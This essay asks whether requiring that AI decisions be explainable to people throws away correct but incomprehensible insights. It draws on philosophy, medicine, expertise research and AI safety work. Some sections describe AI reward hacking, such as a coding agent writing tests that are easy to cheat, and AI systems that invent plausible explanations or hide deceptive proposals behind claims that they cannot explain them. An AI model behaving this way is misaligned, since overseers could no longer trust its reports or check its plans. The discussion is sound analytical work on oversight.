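# Correct AI decisions that people cannot follow: does requiring an explanation reject real insight?

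## The explanation test and the correct decisions it can reject

The explanation test is a proposed standard for decisions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes and that people cannot judge directly. Under it, a decision is acceptable only if a suitable person would endorse it after hearing it explained. Doctors already work under something similar. Few patients can assess a treatment plan themselves, but most can follow the doctor's reasons and agree to the plan because of them. However, the test would reject a correct decision, along with the bad ones, if nobody could explain its grounds in a way people understood.

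In this rule, endorsement means a person's considered agreement to act on the decision, given after the explanation, so a hurried signature does not count. The suitable person may be the one the decision affects or an expert who stands in for her. The word "would" makes the rule hypothetical, so nobody has to hear the explanation if somebody can predict its result. A decision resists explanation for a given person at a given time if nobody can then put its grounds into a form that person can follow and check. A specialist may therefore be able to follow a decision that a patient cannot, and a decision that no specialist can follow today may become explainable within ten years.

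### Where the rule comes from

The idea comes from theories about what is good for a person. The simplest of these equates a person's good with whatever she wants, which fails because people sometimes want things out of ignorance. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, repairs it by imagining a counterpart of person A, called A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and never errs in reasoning from ends to means. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus" knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even if they don't appeal to him.

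Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and counted Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt among their sources. Michael Smith extended the approach to morality. *The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith, 2023) restates his view that judging an act to be right is having a belief about the desires everyone would converge on if fully rational. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) adds that a person's idealised counterpart is best understood as an advisor and not as an exemplar. This matters because someone with perfect knowledge and self-control might safely do things that her actual self should not try.

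Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something similar as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A grants his request but doesn't help him. For humankind as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people who know everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments.

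Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for, among other things, how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to him as he is now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before the point became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish "blankly incomprehensible". Among friends, Yudkowsky thinks, a helper should go only as far as the friend would readily agree, and should defer to him if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

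Yudkowsky draws the line less sharply for an AI. Suppose it is 80% likely that people, once they had grown into something very remote from what they are today, would prize cheesecake above almost everything, and that nobody alive can see why. He says this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. In his view, as those future people become more remote from us, recommendations to do something should lose weight much faster than recommendations against doing something. The explanation test is stricter than his proposal because it gives an incomprehensible recommendation of either kind no weight.

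The closest condition to the test in the philosophical literature is one that Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, places on Railton's advisor. If your fully informed self underwent a religious conversion, which the information permits but does not require, and wanted you to convert too, it would be unreasonable from your current standpoint to follow. Shemmer concludes that the advisor should not give advice without being able to explain why it makes sense for you. Advice that nobody could justify, even in principle, to someone you have good reason to trust is an imposition. The condition is met if such a person could understand the justification, even if you could not, so it allows much advice that would baffle you.

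### A definition or a filter

The explanation test could mean two different things. On the definition reading, endorsement makes a decision right, so the endorser cannot be wrong about it. On the filter reading, a decision is right or wrong whether or not anyone endorses it, and endorsement is a way of choosing which decisions to act on. A comment on the online essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* draws much the same contrast. It describes ideal-advisor theories as "metaphysical", meaning that they are accounts of what is good, and Yudkowsky's proposal as epistemic, meaning that it is a way of finding out what is good.

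Railton's view does not fit the definition reading neatly. He holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make it true that clear fluids are good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus, the advisor, wants them for Lonnie because of those facts. Smith's convergence condition is closer to the definition reading, because it counts something as desirable only if fully rational agents would agree in desiring it. Philosophers still contest the whole approach. Zhuang attacks one version in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, and Smith now regards his own 1994 argument for convergence as a failure.

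Whether a false rejection (a correct decision that fails the test) is possible depends on the reading and on who does the endorsing. On the definition reading, whatever the endorser turns down is wrong by definition. If the endorser is A+, who has unlimited powers of understanding, nothing is too long or too strange for him, and false rejections cannot occur. But nobody can run this test, because nobody has an A+ to consult. If an ordinary person takes his place, the same definition gives absurd results. When a mumbling doctor fails to persuade Lonnie about the fluids, it would follow that the fluids are not good for Lonnie, even though he will go on getting sicker without them. The definition reading therefore needs an ideal endorser. A test that anyone can actually apply has to rely on real people with limited time and training, so it is a filter and can make errors.

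### Four outcomes

A filter can reject a correct decision (false rejection) or pass a wrong one (false acceptance). The table gives one everyday case for each combination of decision (correct or wrong) and result (passed or rejected).

| | Endorsed after the explanation | Rejected after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decision** | A pharmacist tells Lonnie that he is dehydrated, and he drinks water instead of milk. | *False rejection:* a mechanic wants to keep a car off the road because it "sounds wrong" and can say no more. The owner drives off, and the gearbox fails. |
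| **Wrong decision** | *False acceptance:* a builder gives a lucid account of why damp must be coming through the roof. The owner replaces the roof, but the cause was a leaking pipe. | A salesman explains why a cheap kettle needs a five-year warranty, and the customer declines. |

The right-hand column combines two very different reactions. The customer understood the case for the warranty and disagreed with it, whereas the car owner was given no case to assess. Both fail a test that requires endorsement, but the worry about lost insight applies far more to the car owner. The mechanic's advice was also a warning, so under Yudkowsky's asymmetry it might have carried some weight without an explanation. Equally unexplained advice to fit a part would have carried much less.

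The serious objection to the explanation test is that it rejects correct decisions systematically, because a correct decision is more likely to fail when the reasons for it are harder to explain. If so, the wrongly rejected decisions would mostly be those where an AI system's judgement is furthest ahead of people's, and where people had the most to gain from it. Occasional false rejections would be a weak objection, since every test makes some errors.

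### Why a decision may resist explanation

Sometimes the reasons for a correct decision are too long for a person to follow. A delivery firm's route may be the best only because it beats each of millions of alternatives by a few minutes, for a different small reason each time. A person could follow any one of these comparisons but would not live long enough to follow them all. Endgame tablebases, which list the perfect move for every chess position with few pieces, are an extreme case.

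In other cases the reasoning is short enough but uses concepts that the listener lacks. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a well-designed AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his present self might not recognise the person he had become. A different listener may already have the necessary vocabulary and training.

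The explanation test can also reject correct decisions that rely on pattern recognition nobody can put into words, including the person doing it. A mechanic who has heard thousands of engines may recognise that one sounds wrong without being able to say why. Similarly, an AI system trained on examples can produce an answer from internal numbers that contain no statement of why. If the system can also write fluent prose, it may respond to a request for reasons with a plausible story that played no part in the decision. A person who endorses the decision because of that story is endorsing reasoning the system did not use.

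Finally, a decision may be explainable even though nobody has explained it yet. For example, a cook rests dough overnight because her grandmother did. She cannot say what the wait achieves, but a food chemist could work it out in an afternoon.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Teaching helps Fred but doesn't help with the delivery route, and an afternoon's work settles the question about the dough but may not settle the one about the mechanic's ear. Yet at the moment of decision, these cases can look identical to each other and to a plain mistake with no good grounds behind it, because the listener knows only that she hasn't received an explanation she can follow.

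### Short rules and long tables

Much of the dispute is about compression, which means restating the grounds of a decision in far fewer steps or concepts without losing what makes it correct. For example, a table could list the 400 years from 2001 to 2400 and mark each as a leap year or not. A rule could replace the table. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The rule matches the table on every entry, including all 97 leap years, and is short enough for a person to remember.

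Simplifying the rule a little further, to "every fourth year", makes it even easier but gives the wrong answer for 2100, 2200 and 2300. This is no longer compression in the sense that matters, because it drops part of what made the answers correct. A listener who heard only the shorter version would probably endorse it, and would have no reason to suspect an error until 2100.

Not every table has a short rule. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to mark 400 years "yes" or "no", but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ rules shorter than 100 binary digits, and each rule can generate at most one table. So fewer than one table in 2³⁰⁰ has a rule that short. Short rules may still be common in practice, because the tables people care about are not random. The calendar, for example, had a short rule because people built it with one. How often the grounds of good decisions have this kind of structure is an empirical question.

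A short rule can also require concepts that a longer table does not. A child who has not learned division can look up 2096 in the table but cannot use the rule.

### Explaining, certifying and showing that it worked

An explanation gives a person the reasons for a decision in a form she can follow. People may accept two other things in its place, but neither is an explanation.

A certificate is an object that a simple procedure can check step by step, even if no person understands it. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers as evidence that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the claim without knowing how the person found the factors. Formal proofs work this way on a much larger scale. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program checks every step, so a proof too long for anyone to read can still pass. But a certificate covers only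 the exact claim attached to it. For example, a certificate that a bridge design meets its stated load limit doesn't show that the engineers stated the right limit.

The other substitute is the outcome. Railton gives Lonnie a companion, Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Tad's recovery shows that the choice worked but not why, and Railton notes that Tad may have known he was dehydrated or may just have been lucky. One good result is weak evidence about the next decision, so people look for a track record, the measured success of a decision-maker on earlier decisions whose outcomes are known. Outcomes also arrive only after someone has acted, whereas the explanation test is meant to be applied beforehand.

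### The evidence and the four views

Computer programs have produced decisions and results in games, mathematics and engineering that people could not follow at first. In a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, move 37 by DeepMind's program AlphaGo looked to players like an operator's mistake, as DeepMind's David Silver recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In mathematics, AI systems can write proofs that a program such as Lean's checks before any mathematician has understood them. *AI Finds A Way* also reports that search algorithms have proposed designs, including quantum-optics experiments that researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

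People draw four different conclusions about the explanation test. Some think it rejects good decisions and will reject more of them as AI systems improve. Others agree that it rejects good decisions but would still refuse unexplained ones, because a person who cannot follow the reasons cannot tell an insight from an error. A third, more pragmatic group would stop requiring an explanation wherever a certificate or a track record can serve the same purpose. A fourth group thinks that most decisions that resist explanation can be explained later, as with the cook's dough, so the test delays correct decisions more often than it loses them.

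## The case that the test throws away good decisions

An AI system adds little when it decides what a competent person would have decided anyway. Suppose a system plans treatment for 100 patients and agrees with the senior doctor on 80. It may save her time on those 80, but any improvement in treatment has to come from the other 20. For some of these patients, the system points to a blood result she overlooked, and she sees at once that its plan is right. For others, she reads the explanation twice and still can't see why the plan is better than hers. Under the explanation test, the plans she understands are accepted and the rest are rejected, including any that are correct.

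A better system would disagree with the doctor more often. People who think the test throws away good decisions expect those disagreements also to become harder to follow, because the improvements a doctor can easily recognise run out first. If so, the test would discard almost none of the benefit of a system slightly better than the doctor, but most of the benefit of one far better than her.

Decisions that are hard to find are often easy to recognise, but this argument assumes they aren't. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), mention a puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. They also note that Fischer and Kasparov saw chess patterns that other grandmasters could not find alone, although weaker players could see that the idea was sound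 when someone led them through it. If an AI system's lead over people is mostly in finding decisions that people can recognise as good, the test rejects few good decisions, however large the lead becomes. The argument is more convincing for decisions like the delivery route, where no single comparison would make the right choice obvious to a person.

### Counting what the test loses

Some false rejections may be worth accepting if the test also stops enough bad decisions. A simple model shows how many. Let p be the share of a system's decisions that are correct, e the share of correct decisions that people endorse after an explanation, and a the share of wrong decisions that they endorse anyway. A correct act brings a gain g, and a wrong one does harm h. Acting on every decision is then worth, on average,

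pg − (1 − p)h

and acting only on endorsed decisions is worth

epg − a(1 − p)h.

The second policy is better when

(1 − p)(1 − a)h > p(1 − e)g.

The left side is the harm the test prevents by stopping wrong decisions, and the right side is the gain lost when it rejects correct ones.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that people endorse 30% of the correct decisions and 20% of the wrong ones (e = 0.3 and a = 0.2). The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions from a system that is right 90% of the time and from one that is right 99% of the time.

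| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions rejected | 630 | 693 |
| Wrong decisions stopped | 80 | 8 |
| The test beats acting on everything if harm exceeds | 7.9 × gain | 87 × gain |
| Doing nothing beats the test if harm exceeds | 13.5 × gain | 148.5 × gain |

The better system makes only a tenth as many mistakes for the test to catch, but the test still rejects about 700 good decisions. Each mistake therefore has to do much more harm before the test is worth using.

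The last row of the table covers the option of ignoring the system altogether. With p = 0.9, the test is the best of the three policies only when a mistake does between 7.9 and 13.5 times as much harm as a correct decision does good. Below that range, the best policy is to act on every decision, and above it, to act on none. The range shrinks as e and a get closer together and disappears when they are equal. If e is lower than a, the test is never the best policy, because the endorsed decisions then contain a larger share of mistakes than the system's decisions as a whole. This could well happen with decisions far beyond people's understanding, since people may agree more often with a wrong decision whose rationale sounds familiar than with a correct one whose rationale sounds strange.

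The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats p as known, but defenders of the test reply that nobody can know p for decisions that nobody can check. It also treats all correct decisions as equally valuable and all mistakes as equally harmful. The inequality depends on the average value of the correct decisions that the test rejects and the average harm of the wrong ones that it stops. If the rejected insights are worth twice as much as assumed, the thresholds for beating "act on everything" double. If the mistakes that nobody can follow are also the most damaging, the test looks better than it does in the table.

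In the model, rejecting a decision also loses only the gain it would have brought, and people carry on as before. In a hospital, the alternative is usually the doctor's own plan, so g and h have to measure how much better or worse the system's plan is than hers. The model adds up gains and harms, which is reasonable for thousands of delivery routes but less so for a decision that could ruin a company or kill someone. A bad route loses about as much as a good one saves, so the ratio of harm to gain is far below either threshold. A mistaken operation could easily do 87 times as much harm as a slightly better choice does good. The case against the test is therefore strongest for large numbers of small, reversible decisions.

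### What a system learns when approval is the reward

The model also assumes that the system would propose the same decisions whether or not people applied the test. That is unlikely if developers use endorsement in training. They already train chatbots partly by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the kind that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rewarding a system for endorsed decisions could likewise train it to favor decisions that are easy to defend.

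*MONA* (2025) gives the clearest account of this effect, which it presents as desirable. It describes a training method meant to stop AI agents from gaming their rewards over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for whatever its actions eventually lead to, so it can learn a long scheme that scores well in a way nobody intended. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, regardless of what actually happens later. A strategy the overseer can't understand therefore earns no extra approval and probably has extra drawbacks, so the agent has no reason to learn it, even if the agent can understand and reason about it.

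*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the case for accepting this loss. Suppose a coding agent writes the tests that its own program must later pass. If it is rewarded only for passing, it can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. An overseer who rewards tests that look useful will not reward these very highly, even if she doesn't spot the cheat, because they don't seem to cover the problem well. The hope is that overseers will approve plans that work for reasons they understand, and can still do so when the system is more capable than they are.

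Training a system on human approval removes correct strategies that people cannot follow, along with the ones that cheat. This loss is harder to see than an ordinary false rejection. When a doctor turns down a treatment plan, there is a record of the plan, and somebody can later find out whether it would have worked. A system trained on approval may never propose the plan. People might then endorse 95% of its correct decisions and conclude that the test rejects very few good decisions, because the system no longer proposes the ones they would have rejected. To find the loss, someone would have to compare the system with a similar one trained on outcomes.

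Training on outcomes can also go wrong, because the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, as Dharna and colleagues observe. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing itself, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences and then replaced some of them with its own. In Go, the final score shows whether that was an improvement. Where no such measure exists, rewarding apparent results would encourage hidden cheating along with hidden insight.

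Competing for approval doesn't always lead AI systems to pander. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents an economic model of systems that compete for an evaluator's preference. In the basic version, an "ungrounded" system, which lacks the answer, spreads its guesses rather than always giving the answer the evaluator already leans towards. A system that has the answer does best by reporting it truthfully. Guesses drift towards safe, flattering answers under some other conditions, such as when correct answers cluster tightly and one system starts with a better reputation. How much a system learns to please therefore depends on how the feedback works. The model is less informative about whether a system that has the answer will keep offering answers its evaluators can't follow, because it is about guessing by systems that lack the answer.

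### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long prescribed treatments whose effects nobody could explain, and the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they were right to. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. A strict explanation test would have kept both drugs from patients. A patient who agrees to take lithium after hearing that it did well in trials is relying on its track record rather than on an account of why it should work.

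London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors understand much less about disease, so a trial result is often more reliable than the theory behind it. For years surgeons preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Anyone could follow that reasoning, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, although researchers usually have a theory of why each one should work. These cases count against the explanation test because they suggest that a, the rate at which wrong decisions are endorsed, can be high even among experts.

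London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice". *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) treats his view as an argument from consistency, that machine learning should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Boris Babic and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Science*. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they think advocates of explainable algorithms in health care exaggerate the benefits and overlook some drawbacks.

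Critics often cite a system that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. The prediction was accurate, but only because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, some asthmatic patients might have died. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma on the risk score. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose. That is fair, but somebody has to notice the difference, and a doctor who can see asthma lowering the risk score is much more likely to do so.

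Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard give the most direct reply to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They point out that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it properly. People often refuse to follow an algorithm even after watching it do well, especially if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand may therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This is a somewhat odd reply to the worry about lost insight, because it accepts that doctors would be turning down correct advice and recommends building systems whose advice they will take.

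Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict. Rudin argues that simple models can match deep neural networks on structured data with meaningful features, which is common in medicine, and that people who understand a model can find its faults and improve the next version. This threatens London's argument more, because a hospital that insists on a simple model loses no accuracy if that model predicts equally well. But her claim has to be checked for each task, so a hospital would still have to build both models and compare them.

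London wants doctors to use an opaque system only for the particular tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate. Lithium is the same substance for every patient, so results from one group of patients are good evidence about the next. When an AI system recommends a one-off reorganisation of a hospital, there is no comparable series of cases to judge it by. Blackman reviews the published arguments on both sides and finds a convincing case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

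### When unexplained judgement deserves trust

Hospitals offer real examples of skill like that of the mechanic with an ear for engines. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first could not say. A doctor who insisted on reasons would have had to wait for the blood test, and that delay would be dangerous for some babies.

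Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition worked. They agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A nurse who has seen many sick babies meets both conditions. Someone who picks individual stocks or forecasts political events decades ahead has no reliable cues to learn, however experienced he is. His confidence is not evidence that he is right, because people can feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

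Neither condition requires the expert to explain herself. If Kahneman and Klein are right, the explanation test is the wrong way to judge the nurse. It would be better to ask where she learned to recognise infections and how soon she found out when she was wrong. An AI system that has learned from a million scans with confirmed diagnoses would do well by this standard, but the same system would do badly if it were advising on a country's long-term foreign policy.

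Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right, because he didn't wash his hands and was giving them the disease. Kahneman and Klein call an environment "wicked" when it teaches wrong intuitions in this way. An AI system could be misled in a similar way if its decisions influence the results it later learns from.

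Some of what experts can't put into words is inconsistency rather than insight. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a simple formula that imitated how that person weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas did leave out part of how the clinicians judged, but that part was mostly inconsistency, which made their judgments less accurate.

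The nurses' knowledge was real, and researchers were soon able to explain it. They interviewed the nurses in detail about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. This supports the view that good judgements can eventually be explained, although the explanation came too late to help the babies who fell ill before the interviews.

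### Knowledge that people cannot get out of a system

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) gives a reason to expect many more cases like the nurses', but with no equivalent of the interviews. A model that predicts very well what Alice will say next may do so partly by tracking what she is thinking. People can check its predictions against what she says, but they can't check a report of her thoughts, so they have no straightforward way to train the model to give a true one.

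Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also supply it correctly, as when a model that predicts tomorrow well may also predict next month. All other information is inaccessible. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there could train a model on a few hundred days of observations and accurately predict where the planets will be, without learning anything about why the planets move as they do.

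People who refuse to act on such knowledge could lose more than the gains included in the simple model. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on some easily measured number. It would neglect whatever it could not measure, so its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose patience and it would struggle to hire. He worries that people who use only accessible information will fall behind AI systems that use the rest, including systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Elsewhere he describes an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument in physics that nobody can follow. People can build the accelerator and see what happens, or refuse. If they always refuse in such cases, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

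The worry about falling behind assumes that somebody else will act on information that careful people refuse to use. Christiano allows for the alternative of making sure that nobody acts on such information in pursuit of harmful goals. If every company and government applied the explanation test, they would all lose some good decisions, but none would fall behind the others. This would take a lot of coordination, and every participant would have a reason to cheat.

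Christiano also doesn't recommend simply trusting decisions that people can't follow. He argues that an AI needs only some measurable goal to gain power, but to help people flourish it needs a measure of how well things are really going for them. A plan that people can't follow may therefore be brilliant and still serve the wrong goal. Asking the AI for reasons may not help, because if developers reward it for plausible accounts of things they can't check, it can learn to give whatever answer most satisfies the person asking. Christiano would like a way to make the AI report what it actually knows, and in 2020 he saw several approaches worth trying but no obvious way forward.

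## The case for refusing decisions nobody can explain

People who would keep the explanation test can agree that it rejects many good decisions. They worry that someone who can't follow a plan can't tell whether it is brilliant, mistaken or designed to deceive.

In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use AlphaGo's move 37 to illustrate the problem. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move by a program trained to win may well be a good one. Outside games, a baffling strategy may be one people had never discovered, or it may lead into unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer tracks anything people care about. Farquhar and his colleagues doubt that people can always tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to ask.

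Searching for the best plan can make the bad case more likely. Suppose a system scores a million plans and picks at random among those with the top score. Ten plans get the top score because they are far better than anything people have thought of. Another 100 are worthless but get the same score because of a flaw in the scoring. The chance that the system picks a good plan is then 1 in 11, even though the scoring was wrong about only one plan in 10,000. A system can therefore be very reliable on ordinary plans and very unreliable on the strange ones it recommends. This is why defenders of the test object to treating p as known in the earlier cost-benefit model.

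Acting on unexplained advice is riskier when an AI system may be deceptive, because a system with harmful goals can claim that it cannot explain its harmful proposals. Requiring an explanation forces the system to make an argument, and someone might find the flaw in it, though how often people do so is a separate question.

Testing the plan first would help, but this is often impossible. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) considered strategies like those AI systems have learned in complex video games. A program can play a game thousands of times, but a company cannot test a new market strategy on thousands of copies of the economy. They conclude that trust in such strategies has to come from explanations that an expert in the field can use. They also think a simplified model is unlikely to preserve what makes a superhuman strategy work, so these explanations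 may be very hard to produce.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Suppose a company acts on unexplained advice 1,000 times. Each time, the advice has a 99.9% chance of making the company 1% more valuable and a 0.1% chance of destroying it. Each decision adds about 0.9% to the company's value on average, but the company has only a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000 decisions and would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), researchers developed machine learning essentially for low-stakes uses such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in high-stakes decisions even one error could be too many.

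A missed gain is usually easier to recover than a disastrous loss. A company that turns down a good plan this year can adopt it next year if somebody has explained it by then, but a company that has already acted on a disastrous plan can no longer turn it down.

This argument assumes that refusing is safe, which isn't always true. A patient with a few weeks to live cannot wait for researchers to work out why a treatment helps. Operators who ignore an unexplained warning to shut down a chemical plant may lose the plant, while shutting it down would lose them a day's production. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to refuse unexplained proposals for drastic action, but not to ignore unexplained warnings. This is close to the asymmetry that Yudkowsky proposed.

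### Reasons owed even for correct decisions

Some philosophers think people are owed reasons for decisions about them, even when the decisions are correct. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* begins with Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Her real-life example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and they could find nobody to explain why.

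Even if IMPACT was right that one of these teachers taught badly, she could not tell what to improve or check whether the system had confused her with someone else. She lacked what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's behaviour around them and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that people need this wherever an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it.

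She defends a fairly modest right. Institutions must state the general rules behind their decisions and the reasons for those rules, and provide free experts to help people use this information, but they need not trace every calculation. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would rule out procedures so opaque that nobody can learn how to comply with them. She allows vaguer explanations when an institution is handing out benefits, and requires none when little is at stake.

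Knowing the general rule behind a decision can be enough to expose an error. An Australian government system looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to earn $500 every fortnight, including those when he correctly claimed benefits. Once he is told the rule, he can see why his debt notice is wrong.

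Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks explanations are owed mainly to the political community. In his view, good results alone do not justify power. The right people must also exercise it in the right way, and citizens must be able to find out whether they do. He imagines a town that uses a secret system to choose 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. A constable then orders you to pick up some litter. The system really did choose her, but she cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

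Lazar also compares two people who make identical choices that turn out well, one by following an astrologer and the other by understanding why the choices are right. He thinks the astrologer's client has less control over her life, and that a community relying on models nobody understands likewise has less control over its common life. This comparison comes closest to the explanation test because, on this view, understanding and endorsing a decision matter for their own sake.

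Lazar considers the objection that most people would prefer a mysterious treatment to a well-understood one that works less well. He replies that medicine is unusual. Researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. When a government uses an algorithm to decide who gets a visa or goes to jail before trial, some or all of these conditions may be missing.

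Neither philosopher's argument supports the whole explanation test. Someone who loses a benefits appeal and understands the rule has received what Vredenburgh says he is owed, even if he disagrees with the result. Lazar requires that a reasonably competent citizen could establish that a system follows proper rules, uses appropriate evidence and has proper authorisation. An opaque component might meet this requirement in some uses. Both arguments also concern power over people, so they give no reason to reject a delivery route or a mathematical proof.

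Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want from automated systems are difficult, if not impossible, to extract, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Someone who thinks institutions owe people reasons could reply that an institution that can't explain its system's decisions should use a different system. That reply is convincing when a city is deciding whether to fire a teacher, because it can rely on classroom visits instead. It is less convincing where the alternative is much worse than the automated system.

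### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, argued for understandable programs in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982). He described machine learning as making a program's stored information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper to deliver, and added the aim that users should be able to understand it.

His idea of a "human window" is easiest to see in a simple chess endgame, king and rook against king. The three pieces can be placed in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, some of them illegal. A program can store the best move for every legal position and do almost no calculation. Or it can store only the rules and search an enormous number of continuations at each move. A person can do neither. She remembers a few ideas, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and calculates a few moves ahead. The human window is the region between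 these extremes, where a method needs little enough memory and calculation for a person to use it. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino later used the same trade-off between time and memory in chess endgames to ask what a machine's representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human cognition.

Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, two strong chess players, played against an endgame tablebase, a program outside the window. They wanted to ask about its strategy, but neither the program nor its author could describe one, because the only explanation for any move was that it was in the table. In 1983, Danny Kopec and Michie wrote a report on such mismatches between machine representations and human concepts, including their dangers and possible remedies.

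The tablebase is never wrong, so Berliner and Day had no reason to fear a hidden mistake, but they could not learn from the program or discuss a position with it. This matters little in chess but could matter a great deal in a power station, where an operator may have to take over from a program within seconds. If its method lies outside the human window, she cannot continue what it was doing, however good its decisions were. Michie wanted programmers to do more by building an interface made of human concepts. This is compatible with using the table in the meantime where nobody needs to take over.

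### Rudin on the price of understanding

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that models people can understand are often just as accurate as black boxes, which she defines as models that are either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret. If this is right, refusing to use black boxes would often sacrifice little accuracy.

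Her evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included repair notes and records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by using models they could read, because these exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were also simple ones.

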